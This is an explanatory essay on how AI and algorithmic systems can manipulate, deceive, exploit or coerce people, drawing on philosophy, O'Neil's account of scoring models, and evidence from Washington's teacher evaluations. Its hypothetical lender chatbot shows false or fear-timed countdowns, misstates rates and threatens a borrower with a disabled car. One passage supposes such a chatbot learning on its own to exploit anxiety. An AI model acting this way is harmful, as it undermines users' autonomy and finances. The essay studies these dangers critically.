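# Coercion and Manipulation of People by AI Systems: How the Risk Has Been Described and What the Evidence Shows

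## What counts as manipulation or coercion, and what does AI change?

Manipulation and coercion are ways of getting people to act without convincing them. Manipulation exploits a weakness in how someone reasons or feels, while coercion leaves the person's reasoning alone and makes every alternative unacceptable. Both words carry blame in ordinary speech, and both matter in law and medicine because either can invalidate consent. A contract signed at gunpoint, for example, is normally not binding. Artificial intelligence is relevant because software now affects people's choices by ranking what they read, setting prices, deciding who gets credit and holding conversations.

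Until recently, philosophers discussed manipulation mostly in connection with informed consent and seldom studied it in its own right, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). Political theorists have written about coercion for longer, usually as the state's power to punish, but close analysis of the concept began only with a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. Public worry about digital manipulation spread after 2016 with the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm accused of profiling voters and targeting their weaknesses with political advertisements.

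### Six ways to influence a borrower

In a hypothetical case, a woman needs $400 to repair the car she drives to work. She opens a lender's app, where a chatbot handles the whole exchange. The standard loan runs for 30 days and costs $60.

*Rational persuasion* means offering reasons and evidence that a person can examine and reject. The chatbot does this if it tells her that she will owe $460, that the fee works out at about 180 percent a year, and that the garage might let her pay in instalments. Incentives can also count as rational persuasion. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, describe a manager who offers her sales staff overtime pay to stay late. The offer changes their options, but it does so openly and they can turn it down. They also warn that many writers use "persuasion" for any successful influence, including threats, which blurs the line between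 acceptable and objectionable methods.

The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein use *nudging* to mean changing the *choice architecture*, the way options are presented, so that people predictably choose differently, without removing any option or much changing its price. The chatbot nudges when it shows the repayment plans with one already ticked. Few people would complain if the ticked plan is the cheapest and the screen gives that as the reason. They would have more reason to complain if the plan earns the lender most and the lender is counting on tired people to leave the tick alone. For Susser and colleagues, a nudge manipulates when it is hidden and exploits a weakness. Defenders of nudging reply that some option has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot avoid bumping into one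 another but still may not deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door as it closes.

*Deception* is deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. For example, the chatbot tells the driver that the rate is 15 percent a year when it is 15 percent a month. The driver then reasons soundly from a false premise.

*Manipulation*, in a broad sense that leaves room for the disputes below, is influence that bypasses or exploits weaknesses in a person's reasoning. Suppose a customer is using sales software, and her short, hurried replies suggest that she is anxious. The software then shows a countdown saying that her rate expires in four minutes. The rate doesn't actually expire, so this is also deception. To separate the two, suppose instead that the rate does expire at midnight, and the software shows the clock only to customers who seem frightened, at the moment when they seem most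 frightened. Every statement on the screen is now true, but the design still depends on fear to keep the customer from making a comparison she would otherwise make.

*Exploitation* is taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position. The lender infers that nobody else will lend to the driver and charges her $120 instead of $60, stating the fee in large print. She understands the terms and may even gain from the deal, since she keeps her job. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, defined exploiting a person as making use of them by taking advantage of a vulnerability. He denied that this is wrong by definition, though people usually find it shameful.

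*Coercion* is getting people to act by threatening them or removing every acceptable alternative, while leaving their ability to reason intact. Some months later, the driver has a larger loan and is behind on it. The lender switches her car off remotely, and the chatbot tells her the car will restart once she refinances on worse terms. Nobody has tricked her, and she can correctly work out that refinancing is her best option.

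### Threats, offers and the baseline

Nozick tried to state exactly when one party coerces another. In the simplified form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, P coerces Q if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from doing some action A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. The claim indicates that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
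4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason for not doing A is to make that consequence less likely.

The lender wants to keep the driver from refusing to refinance. Its message in the app communicates the threat, the disabled car makes the threat credible, and she signs so that she can drive again. On Nozick's account, this is coercion, but if she refuses and takes the bus, the lender has only attempted to coerce her. Other philosophers, including Grant Lamond, treat coercion as a technique that someone can use even if it fails. The disagreement matters in practice when an automated system sends one message to thousands of borrowers. On Nozick's account, the system coerces only those who give in, while on Lamond's it may be coercive towards all of them.

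A harder problem is telling a threat from an offer, because the two have the same logical form. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. On the usual view, a threat would leave the recipient worse off than she would otherwise be. Nozick defined that baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave will do A. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral one, so the proposal counts as a threat.

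That solution has drawn criticism from both directions. Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preference should count only when the baselines diverge. But if it always counted, a utility company would be coercing every customer it threatened to disconnect for not paying, since customers would prefer free electricity. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book became the standard treatment, used the moral baseline in every case. He held that a proposal is coercive if it would make the recipient worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights, and leaves her no reasonable choice but to give in.

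Whether the driver was coerced depends on the baseline. The lender can say that her contract lets it disable a late payer's car, that it does so with every late payer, and that refinancing therefore improves on her situation. By the statistical baseline, the refinancing deal is an offer. Under Wertheimer's test, the answer depends on whether the lender had the right to disable the car. David Zimmerman proposed a third baseline: what the recipient would face without special interference by the party making the proposal. He imagined an employer who offers a pittance to a destitute person on an island while preventing anyone from building a boat. The deal counts as coercive by this baseline because the car would start without the lender's interference.

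A drawback of moral definitions is that one must settle whether the lender wrongs the driver before one can say whether the lender coerces her. Kiener's *Coercion* illustrates their appeal with two examples. An employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" seems to coerce, and one who says "do your job or I will fire you" does not. But a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" surely coerces, even though the threat is legitimate. Kiener adds that the word "coercion" may serve different purposes in different settings. A threat can be a wrongful interference without being grave enough to invalidate a contract, so a court and a critic might fairly reach different answers about the driver.

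In a 2014 essay that Susser and colleagues follow, the philosopher Allen Wood defined coercing someone as eliminating all of her acceptable alternatives except one. Whether an alternative is acceptable depends on circumstances, though Wood thought there was sometimes an objective fact about it. For example, the same message could go to a borrower with a bus stop outside her door and to one who works nights twenty miles away. Only the night worker would have no acceptable way to refuse.

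On its own, that test also seems to count the $120 loan as coercion, because the driver has no acceptable alternative to that either. Joel Feinberg accepted such results, holding that an offer can coerce even when the party making it did nothing to cause the other's desperation. Joan McGregor thought that using greatly superior bargaining power over a dependent person could be enough for coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion suggests keeping "coercion" for threats, calling the hard bargain exploitation, and then asking whether anyone used coercion to put the weaker party in that position. This division seems more useful because the remedies differ. Another lender or a cap on fees would help the driver who faces the $120 loan, while the driver with the dead car needs someone to restrain the lender.

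### Must manipulation be hidden?

Scholars of technology most often cite the definition of manipulation by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, which also appears in their shorter 2019 paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decision-making by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting her choice. The vulnerabilities include biases that nearly everyone has, such as giving too much weight to the first number one sees, and personal vulnerabilities, such as debt or a particular fear. Strictly, only covertness is essential to the definition. Exploiting a vulnerability is the means, and Susser and colleagues think close targeting makes a hidden influence more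 effective and more worrying.

Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology, thinks it is a mistake to say that manipulation must be hidden. His paper *(Online) manipulation* (2021) borrows a case from Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father Mike thinks the city is too dangerous and tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing that she will feel extremely guilty, and she cancels. This looks like manipulation, although nothing about it is hidden. Klenk adds an online case in which a woman nearing thirty sees advertisements for baby products. She works in targeted marketing and knows exactly why she is seeing them, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

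Klenk's deeper complaint is that, under this definition, influence doesn't count as manipulation if the target sees through it. Whether manipulation has occurred therefore depends on how alert the victim is, and a victim who fails to notice seems partly at fault. The definition also encourages governments to educate the public when they ought to restrain the manipulators.

Susser and colleagues respond to cases in which the influence is open, such as friends parading fine martinis before someone who ought not to drink. He knows what they are doing, so he can weigh it, resent it and defend himself against it. If he truly cannot resist, they have coerced him. If he could resist but drinks anyway, he has acted on bad reasons, and the decision is still his. Openly guilting or tempting someone may also be a failed attempt to do so covertly. Their best point is the distinction between manipulation,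 which requires success, and *manipulative practices*, strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A lender whose countdown fools half its customers has engaged in a manipulative practice towards all of them. Deception also requires success, since a liar has deceived someone only if she believed the lie, but that does not make the deception her fault.

This largely answers the complaint about blaming victims, but it handles Janice's case less well. Mike did not coerce her, because she could have gone to New York, and saying that bad reasons moved her puts his conduct in the same class as an honest but weak argument.

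Klenk himself proposes that manipulation is *careless influence*. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method used shows her any reasons she may have for it. Mike may have been right about the dangers of New York, but he chose guilt because it would work. Parents of small children often manipulate them by this definition, which Klenk accepts because he doesn't intend the word to imply a moral judgment. The definition fits commercial software fairly well. For example, a lender that tests twelve messages and keeps the one that produces the most signed loans has chosen its method without regard to whether borrowers see any reason to borrow.

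In an older account, from 1996, Robert Noggle wrote that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. The result is a faulty mental state: a false belief, an emotion out of proportion, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. The countdown shifts the driver's attention from the fee to the clock and makes her more afraid than her situation warrants. Klenk's paper *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects this approach but calls it the most influential account. One difficulty is deciding whose standards count. Noggle used the manipulator's, so Mike would not count as manipulating Janice, because he sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty. Others use an objective standard. The account also has trouble with nagging, which wears people down without obviously giving them a faulty belief or feeling. In 2025 Noggle widened the theory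 to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of acting against one's own better judgement, which he thinks people make when they give in to pressure.

Perhaps no definition will fit every case. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) places manipulation among rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and the book that this chapter opens argues that manipulation is a cluster of features with no sharp boundary. Barnhill suggests working around this problem by finding the feature of an influence that prompts the complaint and asking whether that feature is objectionable. Sunstein similarly thinks legal definitions need only identify the forms of manipulation that government should regulate. If the chatbot tells the driver that her children are relying on her to get to work, the complaint is that it uses her guilt to sell a loan, and this complaint holds whether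 or not she notices.

### The harm to someone who loses no money

Suppose the countdown works, but the $60 loan is the one the driver would have chosen after an hour of comparison, so she is no worse off financially. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that the lender has still harmed her by interfering with her *autonomy*, her capacity to make meaningfully independent decisions. In their account, autonomy requires both the competence to think through a choice and act on it, and authentic motives, meaning ones a person would endorse as their own on reflection. Manipulation can lead people to pursue ends they have not chosen, or to act for reasons that are not their own. The driver did want a loan, but the countdown gave her a reason for signing that was not her own.

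*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* argues that manipulation can harm someone even when the result is good. Its example is a person whose lifelong bad habit disappears overnight, who would be glad but also confused and suspicious about what had changed him. Damage to how someone decides is a *process harm*, while losing $60 would be an *outcome harm*. On this argument, financial losses are secondary because people who cannot decide for themselves are badly placed to look after their interests. A regulator that counts only money would therefore miss the underlying harm. Proponents of the argument accept that manipulating someone could still be justified to save a life.

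Some cases don't fit well with the argument that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is wavering, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The manipulation seems to increase her autonomy. Yet it would have been better to help her honestly, so the tactic seems wrong in a way that a loss of autonomy doesn't explain. One answer is that the friend undermined her autonomy in a single decision to protect it in many later ones. Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, since so much of it merely smooths social life.

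Coercion harms autonomy differently, by taking away options while leaving deliberation intact. The driver with the disabled car knows exactly what the lender did to her and can complain about it, but the driver who hurried because of the clock may never learn of the manipulation. Customer complaints are therefore a poor measure of how often manipulation happens.

### Who is acting, and what software adds

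All these definitions were developed for interactions between people. Klenk notes that technology can be a tool that people or firms use to manipulate, or might itself be the manipulator. Institutions that use software to make decisions should have their own category between these two.

AI is a *tool* when a sales manager writes the countdown into the chatbot's script. The intention is the manager's, so the definitions apply as they would to a salesman using a telephone.

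In an *institution's decision system*, a model sets the driver's fee, a rule disables her car on the fifth day after a missed payment, and perhaps no employee ever looks at her file. Kiener reports that almost all theorists assume coercion requires a person or group to exert it, and that circumstances alone are not enough. The lender meets this requirement because it is a group and it adopted the rule. Nozick's conditions don't fit this case well, because he built them around one claim made to one person about one action. Scott Anderson's account fits better because it ties coercion to the power to enforce decisions about what others will do. It can therefore count a standing threat, such as the criminal law, as coercive even when nobody can name the particular acts it prevented.

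Institutions can influence people without threatening them, as the ride-hailing company Uber does with its drivers. Uber treats drivers as independent contractors, so it cannot simply order them to stay on the road. Drawing on a 2017 *New York Times* investigation, Susser and colleagues describe an app that notifies a driver who tries to log off that she is $10 away from making $330, an arbitrary target slightly out of reach. The app also lines up the next passenger before the current trip ends. Susser and colleagues add that many drivers probably understand what they are facing, in which case the practice may not manipulate them.

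The remaining possibility is *unplanned behaviour*. The lender might train its chatbot to maximise signed loans, and the system might learn by trial and error to show clocks to anxious customers. The driver would see the same clock as if someone had planned it, though nobody asked for it and perhaps nobody knows about it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require that someone intend the influence to be hidden, and Klenk requires an aim, so it is disputed whether a machine without intentions can manipulate anyone. In the 2022 collection *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk observe that people online often cannot tell who manipulated them, or whether the question makes sense. One chapter in that book treats manipulation by platforms built to hold attention as an emergent effect that cannot be traced to any individual's intentions.

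None of the six forms of influence is new, but software can tailor them to each person while reaching many people at once. A salesman could adapt to his customer but dealt with one at a time, while a billboard reached a whole town with the same words for everyone. Profiles built from purchases, finances and habits often hold thousands of data points on each person and can expose a weakness that the person never disclosed. The scale of influence depends on how long people use their devices as well as how many people use them, and Jongepier and Klenk put worldwide social media use at about two and a half hours a day. The system also tracks how each person responds and changes the next screen accordingly, which the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls "hypernudging". People stop noticing familiar devices, so influence through them can go unnoticed even when nobody tries to hide it.

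The change to coercion is cruder, since coercion requires no insight into anyone's mind. A creditor once had to send somebody to take a late borrower's car. With remote switches, the creditor can use one rule to stop every late borrower's car at the same minute, and each additional threat costs almost nothing.

Most of this describes what the technology makes possible, and experiments are needed to show how much it actually influences people. Susser and colleagues concede that showing an effect on the targets may require evidence that is difficult or impossible to obtain. The history of advertising also gives reason for caution. In 1997 Michael Phillips drew on a large body of research to argue that critics vastly overestimated advertising's power over consumers. A lender could learn whether a clock timed to a borrower's anxiety sells more loans than an ordinary clock by showing each to half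 its customers, but outsiders seldom have those records.

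## What did Cathy O'Neil show about algorithms that put pressure on people?

Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) is about the scores that organisations use to decide who gets a job, a loan or a longer prison sentence. O'Neil is a mathematician who left a university post for a hedge fund, saw the 2008 crash from inside it, and later became a data scientist. Most of the models in her book are simple compared with current AI, but they affected people's lives because institutions acted on the results. The book brought wide attention to one of the best-studied cases of a score putting pressure on people, in the schools of Washington, D.C. The case is well studied partly because public school districts, unlike most lenders, sometimes open their records to researchers.

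### Three tests and a feedback loop

O'Neil calls a harmful scoring model a *weapon of math destruction* and gives three tests for recognising one: opacity (the people it scores cannot see how it works), scale (it can spread to very large numbers of people) and damage (it works against the interests of the people it scores).

O'Neil's worked example is the LSI–R, a questionnaire that prisons in at least 24 American states used to estimate whether an inmate would reoffend. Prisoners fill it in without learning how their answers become a score. Some questions ask when they first dealt with the police and whether their friends and relatives have criminal records, which penalises people from poor and heavily policed neighbourhoods. Rhode Island used the results only to choose inmates for programmes to prevent reoffending, but judges in Idaho and Colorado used them in sentencing. For contrast,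 she describes the statistical models that baseball teams use. Anyone can look up the underlying figures, new games correct the predictions almost daily, and the players want to win, which is what the models are designed to achieve.

O'Neil concedes that her tests for a weapon of math destruction leave room for argument. She includes some models that are still small because she expects them to grow, and some that help many people because they hurt many others. The label is therefore better for drawing attention to a system than for classifying it. Her tests also don't cover whether a model changes what people do. A score can shut someone out of a job without influencing any of their choices, so a weapon of math destruction may involve manipulation, coercion or neither.

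O'Neil's more original idea is the feedback loop, in which a score helps to create the facts that seem to confirm it. Suppose an employer rejects applicants with poor credit scores, believing that people who pay late will also be unreliable at work. A rejected applicant stays unemployed, misses more payments and ends up with a worse score, so the next employer sees what looks like stronger evidence against the applicant. The prison questionnaire may work similarly, since a high score can lead to a longer sentence, more time among other offenders and a harder search for work afterwards. O'Neil infers these loops but does not measure them, so it is still unclear how strong they are.

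Some loops persist because nobody checks the result. If Amazon recommended lawn-care books to teenage girls, clicks would fall and its engineers would notice. But an employer who turns away a good worker never sees the work she would have done. Businesses do get feedback from the money they make, but O'Neil warns that profit then becomes a stand-in for truth. A lender that keeps whichever message sells the most loans can tell from rising revenue that the message sells loans, but not whether the borrowers were wise to sign.

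### Sarah Wysocki's score

In 2007 only 8 percent of eighth graders in Washington, D.C., were performing at grade level in maths. The new mayor, Adrian Fenty, hired Michelle Rhee to run the schools, and in 2009 she introduced a teacher-evaluation system called IMPACT. The district dismissed the lowest-scoring 2 percent of teachers after the first year and another 5 percent, or 206 people, after the second.

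Sarah Wysocki was one of the 206. She had taught fifth grade at MacFarland Middle School for two years, and one evaluator called her one of the best teachers they had ever met. But half of her rating came from a *value-added* model built by a consultancy, Mathematica Policy Research, and her score on it was very low. Such a model estimates how much a class's test scores should have risen, given the pupils' earlier results and circumstances, and attributes any difference between the estimated and actual rise to the teacher.

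Good reviews were not enough for Wysocki to keep her job because value-added scores made up half of a teacher's rating. Dee and Wyckoff (2013) describe the formula in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*. Each component received a mark from 1 to 4, and the district multiplied the weighted average by 100. For teachers like Wysocki, value-added counted for 50 percent, classroom observations for 35 percent, commitment to the school for 10 percent and the school's overall test results for 5 percent. Teachers who scored below 175 were dismissed immediately. Those who scored from 175 to 249 were rated "minimally effective", and two such ratings in a row also led to dismissal. A teacher with the lowest value-added mark got 50 points from it, so she needed perfect marks on everything else to reach 250 and be rated "effective". Few teachers got the lowest mark, but the formula supports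 O'Neil's complaint that one number could outweigh the judgement of everyone who had watched the teacher work.

Wysocki thought her pupils' earlier test scores had been inflated. Many of them came from Barnard Elementary, where 29 percent had tested at an advanced reading level, five times the district average, yet many struggled with simple sentences when classes began. Newspapers later reported unusually high numbers of erased and corrected answers at 41 schools, including Barnard. If staff there had altered the answer sheets, her pupils would have appeared to lose ground in her classroom. A district official, Jason Kamras, called the erasures "suggestive" but said the evidence was inconclusive and the district had treated her fairly. O'Neil objects that the district dismissed Wysocki on the basis of a probability but wanted something close to proof before it would reconsider. Another teacher,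 Sarah Bax, spent months asking Kamras to explain the formula before he told her to wait for a technical report.

O'Neil calls scoring teachers "a powerful tool for behavioral modification". Teachers could lose their jobs if their pupils did badly and earn bonuses of up to $8,000 if they did well, and she suspects that this pressure led some of them to cheat. Dee and Wyckoff give larger sums for IMPACT, with single bonuses of up to $25,000 and permanent raises of up to $27,000 a year. They also note that the best-known cheating allegations concern tests taken before IMPACT began, and that security firms later found critical violations in at most a dozen classrooms a year. Wysocki's pupils would have taken their fourth-grade tests during IMPACT's first year, so O'Neil's explanation remains possible but unproved.

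The book also overstates the algorithm's part in the dismissals. O'Neil writes as if Mathematica's model had marked all 206 teachers as failures. But only reading and maths teachers in grades 4 to 8 had individual value-added scores, and according to Dee and Wyckoff about 83 percent of general-education teachers had none. For those teachers, classroom observations made up 75 percent of the rating. Principals and visiting experts therefore probably accounted for most of the low ratings.

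If Wysocki was right about the inflated scores, her dismissal was an error. It was not manipulation or coercion, because the district was not using it to get her to do anything. The district openly announced the continuing threat to her colleagues, so that threat doesn't fit the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, even though the formula was obscure. Whether it was coercion depends partly on the baseline. An employer may normally dismiss people for poor work, but a teacher may reasonably think she has a right not to lose her job over a number that her employer cannot explain. It also depends on what alternatives a teacher has. Wysocki found a post in an affluent Virginia district within days, but a teacher with less support from her principal might not have.

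### How much of a score is luck?

O'Neil calls it "statistically unsound, even laughable" to judge a teacher by the results of 25 or 30 pupils. An invented calculation shows how far this is right. Suppose that pupils' gains, after all the adjustments, have a standard deviation of 1. The average gain of a class of 25 then has a standard error of 1/√25, or 0.2, which is the typical amount by which luck moves it. Suppose also that the true effects of different teachers have a standard deviation of 0.15. Variances add, so the share of the variation in scores that reflects teaching is:

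0.15² / (0.15² + 0.2²) = 0.0225 / 0.0625 = 36 percent

The other 64 percent of the variation in scores comes from which children happened to be in the class and how their year went, so the same teacher's scores two years in a row would have a correlation of only 0.36.

A teacher whose score is 0.5 below average is in roughly the bottom 2 percent. The best estimate of her true effect is 36 percent of that, or 0.18 below average. She is probably a weaker teacher than most, but there is about a 7 percent chance that she is average or better. A district that dismissed everyone with such scores would raise the average quality of its teachers but lose some good ones. "Laughable" is too strong, because the score carries some information, though much less than its weight in Wysocki's evaluation suggests.

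More data would reduce this kind of error. In the invented example, averaging two years of scores raises the share due to teaching from 36 to 53 percent. Washington's school district, DCPS, eventually made a similar change. According to its *IMPACT Review Evolutions to IMPACT* (2022), value-added scores would become two-year averages, partly to make them more stable, and their weight would fall from 35 to 25 percent.

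Averaging would not have corrected the problem that Wysocki suspected, and adding more pupils from the same school would have repeated it. If ten of her 25 pupils had arrived with scores inflated by half a standard deviation, the class's average gain would have dropped by 0.2 standard deviations, more than the typical difference between one teacher and another.

### Did the threat change what teachers did?

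O'Neil asked how the district could ever learn whether it had been right to dismiss the 206 teachers. Once they were gone, their absence looked like success. Dee and Wyckoff tested a related question, which was how the threat of dismissal affected teachers who still had a choice. A teacher with 249 points would lose her job unless she improved within a year, while a teacher with 250 faced no immediate consequence. Teachers a point apart are otherwise much alike, so a sudden difference in what they do next is probably an effect of the threat. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity* design. The comparison drew on 4,178 yearly records of teachers in the two rating bands.

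In the first year they detected no reliable effect. In the summer of 2011, the district for the first time dismissed teachers who had received two low ratings in a row. Among teachers rated that summer, about 20 percent of those just above the line for a low rating left voluntarily, and those just below it, who were getting their first low rating, were 11 percentage points more likely to leave. The low-rated teachers who stayed scored 12.6 points (0.27 of a standard deviation) higher the following year than they otherwise would have, roughly half of what a new teacher typically gains in her first three years. The timing fits Nozick's condition that the target of a threat must find it credible, since teachers responded only after they had seen the district carry it out.

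The prospect of a permanent raise also seemed to help. Teachers just above the line for "highly effective" gained about 10.9 points, although the estimate fell to 4.3 and lost statistical significance when Dee and Wyckoff included only those within 20 points of the line. Their review of earlier trials suggests that rewards alone often do little. In Nashville, maths teachers who could earn up to $15,000 did not detectably improve their pupils' results. In nine schools near Chicago, ordinary bonuses of up to $8,000 had no effect, but pupils gained substantially when the researchers presented the money as something teachers could lose.

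It is harder to tell whether pupils in Washington gained. Among threatened teachers who stayed, value-added marks rose by about 0.54 on the four-point scale, so their pupils did better on tests. However, only a minority of teachers had these marks, and drilling pupils for the test could have produced some of the rise. The overall improvement has a related weakness, because Dee and Wyckoff measured it with the same IMPACT scores that the district used to make the threat. They checked whether principals had protected their staff with generous ratings. This is less likely because visiting evaluators, who had less reason to be generous, recorded almost the same improvement.

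The federal What Works Clearinghouse (2014), which reviews education research, decided that the 2013 working paper did not meet its standards because it lacked the information needed to judge whether teachers on the two sides of the line were comparable at the start and how many had dropped out of the data. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the effect was absent. The estimates also apply only to teachers near the line. Other teachers may have responded differently, because those far below the line might have given up and those far above it had little to fear.

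Later work further supports the finding. *Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable?* (Dee, James and Wyckoff, 2019) examined a redesigned IMPACT between 2012 and 2016. The district had given value-added scores less weight, partly because they made teachers anxious, and dropped individual scores for two years while schools adjusted to a new exam. An imminent threat of dismissal still led more teachers to leave, and there was qualified evidence that those who returned improved. The University of Virginia's Batten School, a school of public policy, puts the increase in departures at about 11 percentage points, or around 40 percent. The paper also cites a 2017 study of the same district, with two of the same authors, as evidence that IMPACT raised pupils' achievement.

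These results support O'Neil's claim that scoring changes behaviour, but in them the pressure came from the rule that linked a low rating to dismissal, which worked even when the algorithm contributed much less to the rating. They also contradict her picture of a system that did only harm. The effects were uneven, however. *Incentives, Expectancy, and Social Identity* (2022), which covers seven years of the scheme, found that much of the response depended on teachers' race and how hard their targets were. In the same year DCPS acknowledged that its own analysis had found different outcomes for white teachers and teachers of colour. It also reported that many teachers felt they did not fully understand IMPACT, thirteen years after its introduction. DCPS's handbook, *IMPACT* (2025), shows that the district was still using the system in the 2025–26 school year.

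Similar reforms achieved less elsewhere. Education Week (2019) described disappointing results, including from a large programme funded by the Gates Foundation, and reported that the number of states requiring data on pupils' growth in teacher evaluations had fallen from 43 to 34. One reason may be that hardly any teachers were at risk under most schemes. Dee and colleagues cite a survey of 24 states where, for the most part, about 95 percent of teachers were still rated effective or better. Washington could also fairly easily replace the teachers it lost, which many districts cannot do.

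### Colleges that looked for "pain points"

The book's account of for-profit colleges comes much closer to manipulation than its account of teachers, who knew about the threat to their jobs. The colleges' customers often did not know why a recruiter had called or what he hoped to learn. O'Neil describes how colleges looked for people's "pain points", a sales term for the troubles they most want to escape. She draws on a 2012 report by the US Senate's education committee, which had spent two years investigating 30 companies.

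The most striking evidence in that report concerns human recruiters following instructions. Vatterott, a chain of career colleges, used training material that told recruiters to seek out mothers on welfare, pregnant women, the recently divorced or bereaved, people with low self-esteem and people just out of prison or drug treatment. ITT, another chain, taught a sequence of questions called the "pain funnel". A recruiter asked a prospective student to say more about a problem, then how long it had lasted, what it had cost her and finally whether she had given up trying to solve it. The recruiter then presented enrolment as the way out. The 30 companies employed about 35,000 recruiters in 2010, roughly ten for every member of staff who helped students find work.

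Colleges bought search advertisements, tested which versions drew the most responses, and paid firms known as *lead generators* for the contact details of people who had filled in forms online. O'Neil writes that some of these firms attracted people with advertisements for jobs that did not exist or with offers of help in applying for public benefits. Algorithms could determine who saw an advertisement, and databases supplied the telephone numbers, but the questions about failure and shame came from a sales manual. The Senate's evidence shows that an industry deliberately sought out vulnerable people, but not how many more of them enrolled because of the targeting. Researchers later tried to answer that kind of question with experiments on personalised advertising.

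This kind of recruiting combines several of the wrongs defined earlier. A recruiter who gets a woman to dwell on her divorce so that she will sign up is manipulating her, even if everything he tells her about the course is true. If he invents a job-placement rate, he is also deceiving her. Charging high fees, financed by federal loans, to someone who sees no other way out of a dead-end job is exploitation. More than half of the students who enrolled in 2008–09 had left without a qualification by mid-2010, many of them in debt. It is not coercion, because a student could hang up without penalty.

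### Hiring tests, shifts and wellness schemes

Kyle Behm applied for a part-time job at a supermarket after taking time off from college for mental health treatment. According to 99% Invisible's *The Age of the Algorithm*, a podcast episode based on O'Neil's work, a friend at the store told him that a personality test had been a deciding factor in his rejection. His father, a lawyer, filed a class action. The episode compared the test to those used in mental health care, and several readers who described themselves as psychologists objected. One of them, Brenton Wiernik, wrote that hiring tests measure normal personality, cannot diagnose a disorder, and make hiring less biased than unstructured judgement does. Even if he is right, an employer may be wrong to reject someone for traits associated with an illness.

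The supermarket was not trying to influence Behm, so the possible wrongs are error and discrimination. That could change if every large employer in a town used the same test, because an applicant who disliked its questions would then have no acceptable way to avoid answering them. O'Neil has such situations in mind when she compares the force of widely used models to that of law.

Shift-scheduling software predicts how many customers will come each hour and schedules staff to match. Employers save on wages, but workers may learn their hours only a few days ahead, or have to close a shop late at night and reopen it early the next morning. This is exploitation when an employer relies on workers having no better job to go to, and coercion if a manager threatens to cut the hours of anyone who turns down a shift. The same pressure arises in platform work. Hardly any of the scheduling involves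 manipulation, because workers can see exactly what is happening.

Workplace wellness schemes come closer to coercion. In 2013 the pharmacy chain CVS told employees to report their weight, blood sugar, blood pressure and cholesterol or pay $600 more a year for health insurance. Whether this is a threat or an offer again depends on the baseline. An employer could describe the same $600 as a discount for taking part without changing anyone's pay. The $600 also puts more pressure on a cashier than on a manager. O'Neil adds that employers often judge workers by body mass index, a crude ratio of weight to height that can class a muscular person as overweight. A penalty based on it may therefore be both coercive and mistaken.

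### What can a book of selected cases prove?

O'Neil writes that Big Data already has plenty of evangelists and that her book will concentrate on the damage. That is a fair choice for a critic, but it means her cases cannot show how common the damage is, since a dozen harmful models could come from a total of twenty or of twenty thousand.

The cases also don't show that people would have fared better without the models. O'Neil reports that black men in the federal system receive sentences nearly 20 percent longer than white men convicted of similar crimes, and that risk models have by many measures made sentencing more consistent. 99% Invisible cites New Jersey, where the pre-trial jail population fell by about 20 percent after the state replaced cash bail with risk scores designed to limit racial bias. Abolishing cash bail might have caused much of that fall by itself. To judge a score fairly,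 we have to compare it with the judges, principals or loan officers who would otherwise decide, and single cases rarely allow this.

A single case can still refute a general promise, and Washington's officials had promised that the scores would be fairer than human opinion. The district dismissed Wysocki, a well-regarded teacher, over a score that nobody would explain to her, while serious doubts remained about the data. That would be a reason to require an explanation and a proper appeal even if hers were the only case.

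Wysocki's case is less useful for judging what the policy did to the city's schools. O'Neil concludes from her move to Virginia that a poor school lost a good teacher to a rich one. Dee and Wyckoff compared everyone who left the district in 2011 with the teachers who replaced them. Those who left had averaged 255 points on IMPACT in their last year, and their replacements averaged 281 in their first. On that evidence, the district usually gained from the exchange. But the comparison depends on the same scores the district used to dismiss teachers, so settling the matter would take an independent measure of good teaching.

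## What does Julie Cohen mean by modulation?

In *What Privacy Is For* (2013), Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University, uses *modulation* to mean surveillance that keeps adjusting to a person for as long as they use a search engine or a social network. The scores in O'Neil's book, by contrast, came at intervals. A Washington teacher got one rating a year, and Kyle Behm took a personality test when he applied for a job. Cohen argues that modulation changes what people want as well as what they do, and that a democracy whose citizens live with it will gradually lose the capacity to govern itself. She argues from law and social theory and offers no measurements.

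### From the self to the citizen

Cohen argues that no one has a core of settled beliefs and wants. People grow up among families, languages and customs, and their characters develop gradually as they try things out. She finds the opposite, mistaken assumption in most legal writing about privacy, including her own earlier work. Lawyers tend to imagine that people have such a core and that privacy is a wall protecting it from outside pressure. They therefore see losing privacy as unpleasant but not disastrous, because the person can still think and choose.

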